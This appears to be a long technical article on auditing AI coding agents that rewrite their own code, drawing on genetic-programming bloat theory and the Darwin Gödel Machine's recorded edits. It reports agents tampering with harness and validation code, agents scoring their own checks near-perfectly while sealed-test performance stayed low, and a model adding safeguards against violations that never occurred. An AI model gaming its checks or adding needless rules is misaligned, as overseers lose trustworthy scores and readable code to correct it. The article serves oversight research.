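# Auditability of AI agents that repeatedly rewrite their own code

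## What it means to audit an agent that rewrites its own code

A coding agent is a program that does software work, such as fixing a reported bug, by repeatedly calling a large AI model and carrying out the commands the model returns. Because the agent is itself software, it can also edit its own source code. Researchers have built a number of systems that do this repeatedly. The agent edits the program it runs on, and if the edited version passes a test, it replaces the old one and makes the next edit. After fifty or a hundred rounds, the agent may have written most of the program, and anyone who wants to know what it does has to work that out from the code and whatever records exist. Auditability is how far a person with limited time can establish what the agent's code does, what changed and why.

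### The foundation model and the harness

The AI model inside a coding agent is a foundation model, a large trained neural network that takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The harness, which many papers call the "scaffold", is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model that provide these abilities.

Suppose a user asks for a bug fix. The harness puts the bug report and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the foundation model. The model might return a command to search the project for a function name. The harness runs the search, adds the output to the next prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget runs out. The harness code also sets how many times the agent may retry a failed command, which commands it may not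 use, and what it stores for later tasks.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), writes the agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and $\Sigma_t$ is the harness, which the survey divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can improve itself by changing either one. Most self-revising coding agents change only the harness.

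### One self-revision, step by step

A self-revision is one cycle in which an agent edits its own harness and the system then keeps or discards the edited version. In a hypothetical example, the agent first runs a batch of tasks, such as fixing forty bugs from public projects, each with tests that check the fix. The harness logs every prompt, command and error message. The foundation model reads the logs of the failed runs and looks for a cause. In one run, the agent sent the same broken command twelve times in a row and used up its budget. The model proposes a remedy in words, which is to require a different command after three identical failures, and edits the source file that contains the retry loop.

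That edit produces a candidate, which is not yet the running agent. The candidate attempts a set of tasks, and the system applies its acceptance rule, the condition a proposed self-revision must meet before it becomes part of the running agent. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, write this last step as

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the candidate is accepted} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

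where the tilde marks the candidate.

An accepted edit can still make the agent worse in some respects. Zhou and colleagues split the change in score into $F^+$, the share of tasks that only the candidate solves, and $F^-$, the share that only the old version solved. If the candidate fixes six new bugs out of forty but loses four that the old version could fix, then $F^+ - F^-$ is 0.15 − 0.10, a gain of five percentage points, and an acceptance rule based on the total alone would keep it. The gain may also be overfitting, meaning improvement on the tasks used for selection that does not carry over to held-out tasks, which played no part in producing or selecting the agent. Such a rule also measures only whether the agent solves bugs, so an edit that leaves the retry loop unreadable scores as well as a clean one that solves the same bugs.

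Designers can put parts of the system, typically the files that hold the tests or the acceptance rule, out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, a candidate can look better because it changed the logging or the validation step. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of real self-improvement runs that found tampering with the harness in several systems, and some of those edits survived in the ancestry of the agent that came out best.

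### Four parts of auditability

Size is the easiest part to measure. An auditor can count lines of code and modules (the files or units that make up a program) after every accepted self-revision and plot the results. Growth alone proves little, since 2,000 extra lines may be justified if the agent now solves twice as many held-out tasks. Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in performance, so the size curve needs a performance curve next to it. Line counts are also a poor guide to a change's importance. Zhou and colleagues point out that a small edit to a control rule can affect many later decisions, which makes the scope of a change more informative than its length. For example, moving a validation step ahead of a resource-intensive rewrite might take one line.

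Programs of the same length can differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. A common measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each simple `if` or loop adds 1. Testing every independent path takes about that many test cases. Another measure is duplication, the share of code that appears more than once in the same or nearly the same form. Duplication matters because fixing one copy leaves the others broken. Software can compute both measures for hundreds of versions with little computation, but they are only proxies and don't detect problems such as a misleading function name or two distant modules that each depend on how the other happens to work.

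Another factor is how easily a person can review the changes, which depends on how many lines and files each self-revision touches and how often the agent revises itself. A ten-line change is easy to check, but 300 of them in a day add up to 3,000 lines. A person who reads 200 lines an hour would need 15 hours to review them.

Traceability requires a complete lineage, the chain of saved versions and changes that leads from the first agent to a given later one. An auditor can test whether a lineage is complete by applying the recorded changes in order to the first version and checking that the result matches the running program. A good lineage also attaches a reason and a test result to every change. For published experiments, Zhou and colleagues also want a record of the task order, the evaluator version, and both the adopted and the rejected candidates. Without the rejected candidates, a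 reader cannot tell whether a change beat two alternatives or two hundred. Lineage also matters for repairs. In one experiment that the survey describes, removing harmful stored procedures from an agent recovered only part of the lost performance, because procedures written later had inherited the errors. Whoever repairs the agent has to be able to find those later procedures too.

An agent can do very well on one of these parts and badly on another. Suppose an agent revises itself fifty times, each time adding a four-line `if` statement to the function that picks the next command. The log is complete, with a reason, a score and a parent version for every change. A reviewer could check any one change in a minute, and the program has grown by only 200 lines. But the function now contains fifty branches in a row. Its cyclomatic complexity is at least 51, and if the conditions are independent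 of each other, there are $2^{50}$ possible routes through it, or roughly a million billion. A reviewer could have had good reason to approve every change and still be unable to describe what the function does.

Code can also be easy to read when its history is missing. An agent might rewrite its main file from scratch in every round and save only the newest copy. The file stays at 400 lines with sensible names, and a competent programmer can read it in about an hour. But if round 10 had a limit on deleting files and round 50 has none, nobody can establish when the agent removed the limit or what test result justified removing it.

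### Harness code and weights

Harness code is easier to inspect than model weights because people designed programming languages to be readable. Functions have names, standard tools show the exact difference between two versions, and a programmer can undo one change while keeping the rest. Weights have no such names, and the changes that training makes to them are hard to separate. Ren and colleagues observe that a bad prompt is easy to revert, whereas a regression that training has absorbed into the weights is notoriously hard to trace. Restoring an older copy of the weights removes the regression, but also everything else the model has learned since.

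A model can also change its own weights by writing code. In a November 2026 preprint, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session that blocked all training. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits. In its best session, it raised its accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, largely, it seems, by becoming less likely to run on until the token limit. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight such sessions. A 9-billion-weight model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

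One operation available in those sessions replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W - \alpha u u^\top W$, which weakens the matrix's output along a direction $u$ in the model's internal state by the fraction $\alpha$. An auditor who knows some linear algebra can follow this but may still not know what $u$ stands for or which other abilities rely on it. Line counts are also a poor measure of how much an edit changes. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a related project with a much smaller model, an edit consists of the name of a matrix and a short array expression, and it can change up to 8 million values.

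Traceability, however, can be excellent. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Fan and colleagues say that people can read and undo these edits "like a commit" (a recorded software change), and they want a person to confirm every self-made model before anyone uses it. Such a weight edit resembles the agent described above that has a perfect log but a function nobody can describe. The result is preliminary because it comes from one team and one model family, mostly on maths problems. Each session also started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

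Even readable harness code cannot show an auditor everything that an agent calling a foundation model will do. An auditor can read the line that sends a prompt to the model and the line that runs whatever command comes back, but the command itself appears nowhere in the code. Ren and colleagues make the same point formally when they treat the agent's behaviour as a function of $\theta_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ together. Some experimental evidence supports it too. One study in Zhou and colleagues' survey gave models of different strength the same kinds of stored guidance and found that weak models often failed to use it, so agents with identical harness text can behave quite differently.

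How much an auditor can learn from reading the harness therefore depends on the kind of line. If code intercepts every command that would delete a validated output file, the auditor can conclude that those files are protected from such commands, as long as the check is correct and complete. From a prompt asking the model not to delete the files, the auditor learns only what the model was asked to do. The harness still deserves attention because changing it can affect an agent's quality even when the model stays the same. Zhou and colleagues report that quality rose and fell with changes to the harness across 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent, while the foundation model was held fixed.

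### What agents revise in practice

Zhou and colleagues sorted the 108 methods in their survey by the part of the agent that each mainly changes. Of these, 51 change what the survey calls assets: stored memories, written procedures, tools and prompts. Another 43 change the architecture, meaning the code that controls the order of steps, the retries and the division of work. Assets and architecture are both outside the foundation model, so they count as harness. Only 14 methods change the weights. Of the fourteen commercial products that the survey lists as of September 2026, eleven retain changes to assets only, three retain changes to the architecture, and none is documented as updating its weights from a customer's code. The collection is curated, so the proportions are at best a rough guide to the field, but they suggest that most self-revision happens where a person could in principle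 read the result.

Few methods in the survey appear to check that the result stays readable. The survey records what evidence each method uses to construct or select a change. Of the 108 methods, 99 use test results or other execution outcomes, 87 use records of the agent's actions, and five use human judgments, such as code review comments. Quality attributes are used by 21, but that category covers speed, memory use and security as well as maintainability and reviewability, so the number of methods that consider maintainability is at most 21 and probably much lower. Methods that revise procedures and tools use quality attributes more often than the rest, which is a little unfortunate because edits to control code usually affect more of an agent's decisions than a new procedure or tool does.

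Zhou and colleagues expect repeated self-modification to cause "harness bloat". An agent may fix a failure locally by adding a prompt rule, tool wrapper or routing condition, while leaving in place the mechanism that caused it. Repeated many times, this makes the harness larger, more entangled and harder to audit. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, have likewise warned of code that people can no longer interpret. The argument is plausible, and an experiment called Phantom Guardrails shows that a model can add unnecessary components even when there is no real failure to fix. When a model that proposed harness changes saw harmless input resembling a familiar rule, in 15 of 60 runs it installed a safeguard against a violation that had never occurred. It never did so with featureless input. The loop could only add components, so the useless safeguards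 stayed.

Growth is not inevitable. Another system in the survey selected bundles of written procedures for both task success and running cost, and many of its successful edits were deletions or substitutions. Because the acceptance rule included cost, an edit could succeed by shortening the guidance. The survey recommends making removal a normal operation, setting complexity budgets, retiring redundant components and testing accepted changes in held-out software environments.

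Who accepts the changes also matters. Ren and colleagues argue that an agent that both proposes and accepts its own changes gets caught in a self-confirming loop, and they recommend treating such an agent as untrusted code. Experiments in the other survey support this argument. Agents that wrote their own checks gave themselves nearly perfect scores while their performance on sealed tests stayed low or fell, and an external decision to accept or reject changes improved results across six models.

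An auditor can ask two questions about any agent that has rewritten its own code many times: how did the code change, and what determined which changes were kept?

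## Genetic programming: why evolved programs grow

From the early 1990s, long before language models could write code, researchers in genetic programming were measuring how programs change under repeated automatic revision. In this method, a computer recombines parts of programs and selects the results by score. The idea of bloat comes from this field, where programs kept growing after their scores had levelled off, in extreme cases to thousands of times the size that the problem required.

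### How the method works

John Koza, whose 1992 book established genetic programming, represented each program as a tree. The tree for $x \cdot x - x$ has five nodes: a minus sign at the top, a multiplication and an $x$ below it, and two more copies of $x$ below the multiplication. A run starts with a population of small random trees, often several hundred. The system runs each program on a set of test cases and gives it a fitness, a score for how close its outputs come to the right answers.

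Fitter programs have a better chance of becoming parents. Under tournament selection, for example, the system draws seven programs at random and picks the fittest. Subtree crossover then makes a child by copying one parent and replacing a randomly chosen branch of the copy with a randomly chosen branch from the other parent. The children replace the old population, and the cycle repeats. The system chooses branches without regard to what they do, so most children are no better than their parents, and the method relies on making a great many of them with little computation for each.

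Some growth is useful, because the initial random programs are often too small to solve anything. But researchers noticed that average program size stayed flat for a few generations and then climbed quickly, with no matching rise in fitness.

### An experiment with almost no size limit

Most systems cap program size, which hides how far programs would grow. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000), Langdon evolved populations for up to 600 generations with a size limit of one million nodes. In one of his two problems, the programs had to reproduce $x^4 - x^2$ at ten points between −1 and 1. Each population held 50 programs built from the four arithmetic operations, $x$ and some constants. Crossover produced 90% of the children, and there was no mutation. The problem is easy, since the eleven-node program $(x \cdot x) \cdot (x \cdot x) - x \cdot x$ solves it.

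Nine of the ten runs bloated, and three stopped early because they hit the million-node limit. Most generations contained no program better than the best one found before, so improvement cannot explain the growth. The run that stayed small was a failure. By generation 7 it had found a fairly good three-node program that it could not improve on, and copies soon made up about 90% of the population.

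Averaged over the runs, the trees became about 2.4 levels deeper per generation. A typical random binary tree with $n$ internal nodes has a depth of about $2\sqrt{\pi n}$, so a tree twice as deep has about four times as many nodes. If depth rises steadily, size should therefore rise with the square of the number of generations. Langdon fitted size to a power of the generation number and found an exponent of about 1.0 for generations 12 to 50 and 1.9 for generations 12 to 400.

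On the other problem, a logic function with 64 possible inputs, the exponent reached only 1.5 in populations of 500 programs. The programs had become so large that crossover often changed none of their outputs, and in some generations every program had the same fitness, so selection could not favor any of them. Langdon attributed the slower growth to this, which fits an earlier experiment. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail, with and without selection by fitness, and concluded that selection causes the growth.

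### Why selection by score produces longer programs

One explanation is that inert code makes crossover less likely to change what a program does. Inert code either never runs or has no effect on the output, such as a branch whose result is multiplied by zero. If two programs each have ten active nodes, but one has 20 nodes in total and the other has 100, a crossover point picked at random lands in active code half the time in the short program and a tenth of the time in the long one. The long program's children are therefore more likely to behave exactly as their parent did. Once improvements are rare, a child that is as good as its parent does well, so long programs leave more descendants.

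In his doctoral thesis, Soule tested this on three problems from very different fields and found that protection was a definite cause of growth but could not explain all of it. Protection also depends on how the system makes changes. Poli showed that padding gives no advantage if mutation strikes every node with a fixed probability, because the risk to the active code then depends only on its size.

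Soule proposed removal bias to explain the growth that protection doesn't account for. In a tree whose branches have no side effects, everything below an inert node is also inert, so inert code tends to sit in small branches at the edges. Crossover can remove one of these branches without harm, but a larger cut would probably remove active code too. The branch inserted in its place can be any size. If a 50-node branch replaces a five-node inert one, the outputs stay the same and the program grows by 45 nodes. Children that keep their parent's fitness are therefore larger than the parent on average. In Soule's tests, this effect was large enough to account for the remaining growth.

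Langdon and Poli offered a more general argument that doesn't depend on the kind of crossover used. Many more long programs than short ones have any given score, because the number of programs rises roughly exponentially with length, while the share that reach a given score hardly changes above a certain size. For example, binary trees with three internal nodes have five possible shapes, and those with ten have 16,796. A search that wanders among equally good programs will therefore mostly find long ones.

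This argument implies that populations should drift towards the most common tree shapes, and Langdon's populations did. It doesn't explain why depth rises steadily, but combined with Langdon's observation that it does, the argument predicts quadratic growth. The protection argument gives no rate, and had led some researchers to expect exponential growth.

The explanations are compatible, and I see no reason to expect that only one is right. Protection and removal bias describe what random cutting does to a tree, and the counting argument describes the set of programs that any search has to move through.

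### The size equation

Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee derived an equation that every explanation of bloat has to satisfy. On average, subtree crossover inserts as many nodes as it removes. The expected mean length of the next generation is therefore just the average length of the programs chosen as parents. If a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, the expected change in mean length $\mu$ is

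$$E[\Delta\mu] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar f}$$

where $\ell$ is length, $f$ is fitness and $\bar f$ is mean fitness. The covariance is positive when longer programs tend to be fitter. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* writes out the same formula as a special case of Price's equation, a result from evolutionary biology, for a trait that offspring inherit exactly. A child's length usually differs from its parent's, but under crossover the gains and losses cancel on average.

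The formula assumes that the rule for choosing crossover points treats both parents alike, that no other operation changes the average length, and that selection is proportional to fitness. Langdon's runs used tournament selection, which violates the last assumption, so applying the formula to them requires the actual selection probabilities. The formula gives an expected value, and a single generation can fall above or below it.

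Take four programs with lengths 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses 1, 2, 2 and 3. Mean length is 25 and mean fitness is 2. The covariance is the average product of the deviations from these means:

$$\frac{(-15)(-1) + (-5)(0) + (5)(0) + (15)(1)}{4} = 7.5$$

Expected growth is 7.5 / 2 = 3.75 per generation. The selection probabilities give the same answer, because the expected length of a parent is 28.75.

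If every program has the same fitness, the covariance is zero and so is the expected growth, as in the generations of Langdon's logic problem where all scores were equal. Bloat continues only if some shorter programs score worse. According to a later explanation of bloat, crossover keeps producing very small programs that cannot solve the problem. Selection discards these, so the average length rises even though extra length does not help the programs that remain.

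### Putting a price on length

The equation suggests a remedy. Parsimony pressure replaces fitness with $f - c\ell$, so that every unit of length costs a program $c$ units of fitness. The covariance between length and the new fitness is $\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$, which is zero when

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

In the example, the variance of length is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) / 4 = 125, so $c$ = 7.5 / 125 = 0.06.

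| Length | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness after penalty | Chance after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.4 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 25% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.6 | 30% |

The expected length of a parent is now 2 + 8 + 3 + 12 = 25, so expected growth is zero. The system has to recompute $c$ in every generation because the covariance and variance keep changing. Poli and McPhee used this method to keep mean size close to a chosen target in runs of 500 generations on a logic problem.

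In the table, the 40-node program has the highest fitness and was the most likely parent before the penalty, but it no longer is afterwards. If the only route to a full solution leads through that program, the search is now less likely to take it. A fixed $c$ is riskier still, because programs bloat anyway if it is too small, and the population collapses into tiny programs that solve nothing if it is too large.

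A simpler method is a hard cap, where the system rejects any child above a set number of nodes or levels. If the cap is smaller than the smallest program that solves the problem, no run can succeed, and people rarely know that size in advance. A common rule of thumb is to estimate it and add 50% to 200%. Caps also affect the search surprisingly early. On a similar formula-fitting problem, Langdon calculated from the growth rate that a conventional limit of 17 levels would start to affect the search around generation 12, and it did in the run he plotted. When many programs are near the cap, fewer crossovers are possible, and the population may settle on a poor solution. If the system copies the parent whenever a child is too large, parents close to the limit get copied most, and the population fills up with programs just under the cap.

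Designers can also make size a second objective. The mildest version selects the shorter program only when two programs have equal fitness, so a program that scores even slightly higher wins however long it is. Another version keeps every program that no other program beats on both size and fitness. This preserves a range of trade-offs but fills part of the population with very short programs that solve little.

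Controlling program size need not hurt overall performance. *The Root Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* reports that simple changes to the selection procedure eliminated bloat without hurting performance, and that eliminating it could bring a benefit that increased with problem difficulty. Short programs can still overfit, so a size limit does not replace testing on held-out tasks.

### When a language model writes the edits

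Much of this theory assumes random edits, but a language model reads the program, and often its test results, before proposing a change. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) therefore describes such edits as learned proposals rather than blind perturbations. It also notes that classical crossover takes almost no computation, which allowed millions of evaluations over large populations, whereas every edit by a model takes a lot.

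The protection argument mostly fails when a model chooses what to edit. Padding lowers the chance that a random cut hits active code, but a model can edit a retry loop directly. The original form of removal bias also fails, because it depends on swapping random branches. A looser version may still apply, because deleting code the model doesn't fully understand can break a test, while adding a special case next to it usually won't. This is only a hypothesis. The counting argument is weaker too, because a model does not sample evenly from all programs with a given score, and its coding habits matter more than how many long programs exist.

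The size equation can accommodate those habits if it includes the term that crossover cancels:

$$E[\Delta\mu] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar f} + \frac{E[f\,\Delta\ell]}{\bar f}$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the average change in length when a given program is edited. Suppose a model adds two units of length per edit, whatever the program. Expected growth in the example rises from 3.75 to 5.75, and the penalty of 0.06, which had stopped growth, now leaves growth of 2 per generation. Keeping the mean length constant would require a $c$ of about 0.066.

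*X-evolve* (2025), which describes a system in which a model searches for mathematical constructions, seems to show the effect of this extra term. The paper reports giving up on choosing short parent programs to control length, because current models tend to be verbose and the method did not work. Choosing short parents affects the covariance, but the models' verbosity enters through the extra term.

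A model's edits can also shorten code. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), where a model evolves control programs, raising the budget from 45 to 200 model calls increased the success rate from 40% to 70% and cut the code from 80 lines to 59. A comparison of two budgets is weak evidence for a general tendency, but it shows that better programs need not be longer.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems in which language models repeatedly revise programs, with 100 iterations per run. On maths problems, the best program at the end of the median run was 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On programming-contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, length hardly changed. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run, so the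 models also deleted a good deal of code.

This is far less growth than in Langdon's runs, but the lineages were short. In the median maths run, only six parent-to-child steps separated the final program from the first. If each step multiplies length by the same factor, a third more code in six steps is about 5% per step, and 100 steps would make the program more than 100 times as long. If each step adds a fixed amount instead, 100 steps would make it about 6.5 times as long. We cannot tell from the data which is closer to the truth. Pelleriti and colleagues also measured only the best program so far, whose length cannot change until a better one appears, so growth at a constant score would not show up in their curve. Growth can be much larger in practice, as with yoyo, an agent that revises its own code and went from 200 lines to over 100,000 in 107 days.

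Many self-revising agents keep only a current version and a candidate instead of a population. With a single parent there is no covariance, so growth depends on how much code the model's edits tend to add or remove and which edits meet the acceptance rule. In 1990s experiments on the ant problem, searches that kept one program at a time did not bloat when replacement branches were on average as large as the ones they replaced, while populations bloated even under that condition.

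Just as in genetic programming, selecting self-rewriting agents on score alone does not penalize length. An edit that solves one more task gets the same credit whether it adds ten lines or 400. If the selection rule also accepts ties, it lets through edits that do nothing. Requiring a strictly higher score blocks most of these, although a useless edit can still pass when scores vary by chance from run to run.

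The old remedies can also be built into the acceptance rule. *Evolutionary thoughts* (2025), which combines a language model with evolutionary search, lets no program exceed the length of the best one by more than a set margin, and prefers the shortest of the most accurate programs. It does this because programs can otherwise accumulate branches that the training data never reach, which may reduce performance on the test set. In Ouroboros, a self-revising agent, the size rule is instead a written instruction, which the model may not follow. Even a cap enforced in code can lead a model to put more into each line, which keeps the program within the limit but makes it harder to read.

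## The Darwin Gödel Machine: eighty rewrites and a record of each

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the basic loop of genetic programming to coding agents, except that each program is a complete agent and the parent writes the edit that produces its child. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents the system as a practical relative of the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The DGM uses test scores instead of a proof. It archives its agents and the edits that produced them, so a reader can trace the best agent back to the first and check every change in between.

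### From parent to child

The first agent's harness is deliberately simple. It gives the foundation model one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. A run lasts 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

To choose a parent, the system gives every agent in the archive a weight. The weight depends on $\alpha$, the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and $n$, the number of its children that can edit code:

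$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of the tasks and has four children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The second solves 40% and has one child, so its weight is 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.13. The third solves 20% and has no children, so its weight is 0.05. Their chances are about 35%, 48% and 17%. The system is most likely to pick the agent with the middle score, but even weak agents always have some chance of becoming parents.

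A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then proposes an improvement. It receives the parent's source code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. A fixed prompt instructs it to list possible improvements, choose one and write it up as a GitHub issue, the format programmers usually use to report bugs and request features. The prompt calls for general improvements and rules out `while True` loops because they can leave the agent stuck. The parent receives the issue as an ordinary coding task, with its own source code as the project to edit.

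Showing the hidden tests to o1 could leak answers into the harness. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and edits and found no sign of memorised solutions.

The child then takes a staged test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects that people have checked are solvable. It first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts a further 140, for a total of 200. The staging saves money, since 60 tasks cost about $350, but the full run still cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

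A child agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, whatever its score. The score does affect its chance of becoming a parent. In the SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) met the condition for entry. No person approves the edits, and neither code size nor readability counts at any point, so the DGM has no equivalent of the parsimony pressure used in genetic programming.

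### What the 2025 runs achieved

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the foundation model, the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share of exercises solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In that run, o3-mini worked on the exercises and Claude wrote the revisions to the agent's code.

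Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with two reduced versions of itself. In one, the first agent wrote every edit, so agents with better tools never used them to revise themselves. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot tasks used for selection, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system. The other version dropped the archive and always edited the latest working agent. It reached 23.0% and 14.0%, close to the starting agent's scores.

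On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained did not require any agent to get better at editing itself. The exact gaps are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Those three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The archive seems to have mattered because two agents on the route to the best one, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepts only improvements would have discarded them and lost their descendants, including the best agent. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent's potential for self-improvement by the combined performance of its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The lineage is therefore used to select agents as well as to audit them.

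The 50.0% score may partly reflect overfitting, because the same tasks helped to select the agent. They also come from only three projects: 153 of the 200 are from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy. The Polyglot results offer a partial check. The score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used for selection, and by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks. Some of the apparent Polyglot gain therefore came from selecting on a small, noisy sample, but most of it remained on the full benchmark.

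Testing each evolved agent on the benchmark it did not evolve on gives a cleaner test. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% solved by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the foundation model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The Polyglot agent gained much less from its evolved harness when a Claude model replaced o3-mini. Its score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take all of these results as evidence of general improvement. The SWE-bench results support that conclusion well, but the Polyglot harness seems to have suited o3-mini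 in particular. Later work on Terminal-Bench tests for overfitting more strictly.

### The six edits behind the best agent

The run produced 80 agents, but the best one on SWE-bench is only six self-revisions away from the first. The paper includes all six as diffs, which list the lines each edit adds and removes. The line counts below are lines added minus lines removed.

| What the edit added | Program lines | Test lines |
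|---|---|---|
| A check for empty or test-only fixes, with up to three attempts | +73 | +77 |
| Viewing a chosen range of lines | +57 | +54 |
| Replacing one exact piece of text, instead of overwriting the file | +30 | +65 |
| Summarising the conversation when it gets too long | +77 | 0 |
| Producing up to three candidate fixes and picking one | +41 | 0 |
| Showing earlier attempts and their test results to later ones | +30 | 0 |
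| Total | +308 | +196 |

The six edits added roughly 380 lines of program code and deleted roughly 70. The main file grew from 203 lines to 347, and the editing tool's file from 155 to 242. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% and it also improved on held-out tasks, so this growth as a whole is not bloat, although individual lines may be unnecessary. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read everything the six edits added in about three hours.

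The record also lets a reader check for gaps. Each diff includes a short fingerprint of the file before and after the edit. The edit that added the check for empty fixes left the main file with the fingerprint 9a2cc2f. The next recorded edit to that file, which added the candidate fixes, started from the same fingerprint, so nothing else changed the file in between. The editing tool's fingerprints match in the same way.

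Complexity grew faster than length. Three of the six edits changed the same function, `forward`, which controls how the agent works on a task. It originally only built a prompt and called the model, with a cyclomatic complexity of 1. Going by the diffs, the complexity rose to 6 with the repeated attempts, 7 with the candidate fixes and 12 with the history of earlier attempts. A programmer can still follow a function with a complexity of 12, but `forward` reached that level in only three edits.

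One edit both simplified and improved the agent's tools. The first agent could change a file only by writing out the whole file again. The edit that introduced text replacement removed this command, which is partly why it added only 30 lines of program code. Another agent in the archive, node 6, had pursued the same goal by keeping the old command and adding separate modes for editing by line and by piece of text, which took 162 net lines in the same file. Node 6 scored 23.3%, while node 24, the agent with the simpler replacement command, scored 40.5%. The edits alone may not explain this gap, because node 24's parent had already improved in other ways. But node 6's extra code also included a check that could reject legitimate edits near the top or bottom of a file, which may have lowered its score.

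The paper appears to swap the written reasons for these two agents. The suggestion printed for node 6 is for the replacement command that node 24 has, and the one printed for node 24 is for editing by line or token, as in node 6. This is probably a slip in preparing the appendix, but a reader who relied on the printed reasons without looking at the code would misunderstand both agents.

Reading the code also reveals faults that the benchmark did not filter out. The check for test-only fixes treats a file as a test if its path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. A file at `package/tests/test_x.py` matches none of these patterns, so the check counts a fix that changes only that file as a change to the program.

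The summarising edit has two more serious problems. According to a comment in the code, the summary keeps tool results unchanged, but the code keeps only the system message, a summary and the two latest messages, so anything in older tool results that the summary omits is lost. And if the two latest messages alone are too long for the model, the function summarises, fails and calls itself again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The diagnosis prompt had banned `while True` loops to prevent this kind of endless repetition, but the ban did not cover a function that calls itself. An outside time limit would eventually stop the run. This edit added more program code than any of the others and had no tests.

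The best Polyglot agent came from four edits, one of which is the kind of local fix that Zhou and colleagues expect to cause harness bloat. An early edit added code that estimated how many tests had passed by counting occurrences of "ok" in the output, which also counts every "not ok". A later edit added separate code to read test results in Python, JavaScript and Rust, but kept the faulty count for the other languages.

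Another of the four edits made the editor insert text one line lower than before. The tool's description, which the model reads before using the tool, stayed the same. In the diff, the edit looks like a minor correction with an explanatory comment, and a reviewer who did not compare it with the description could easily approve it.

### Safeguards and a warning

Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with strict time limits and restricted network access. They let the agents revise only their own Python code, monitored scores and edits, and did not use the evolved agents in real projects. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

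The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also warns that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", making agents harder for humans to understand and control. None of the paper's safeguards directly addresses this risk. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't stop the agent's code from becoming unreadable. The paper also reports no measurements of size or complexity, so it doesn't show whether the other agents in the archive are as readable as the best one.

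The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that a system like the DGM could make itself more transparent if its evaluation rewarded transparency. That seems feasible for simple measures such as length or complexity. Rewarding actual clarity would be harder, because the system would need a score for it, and another experiment in the paper shows that such scores can be gamed.

### A perfect score from removing the markers

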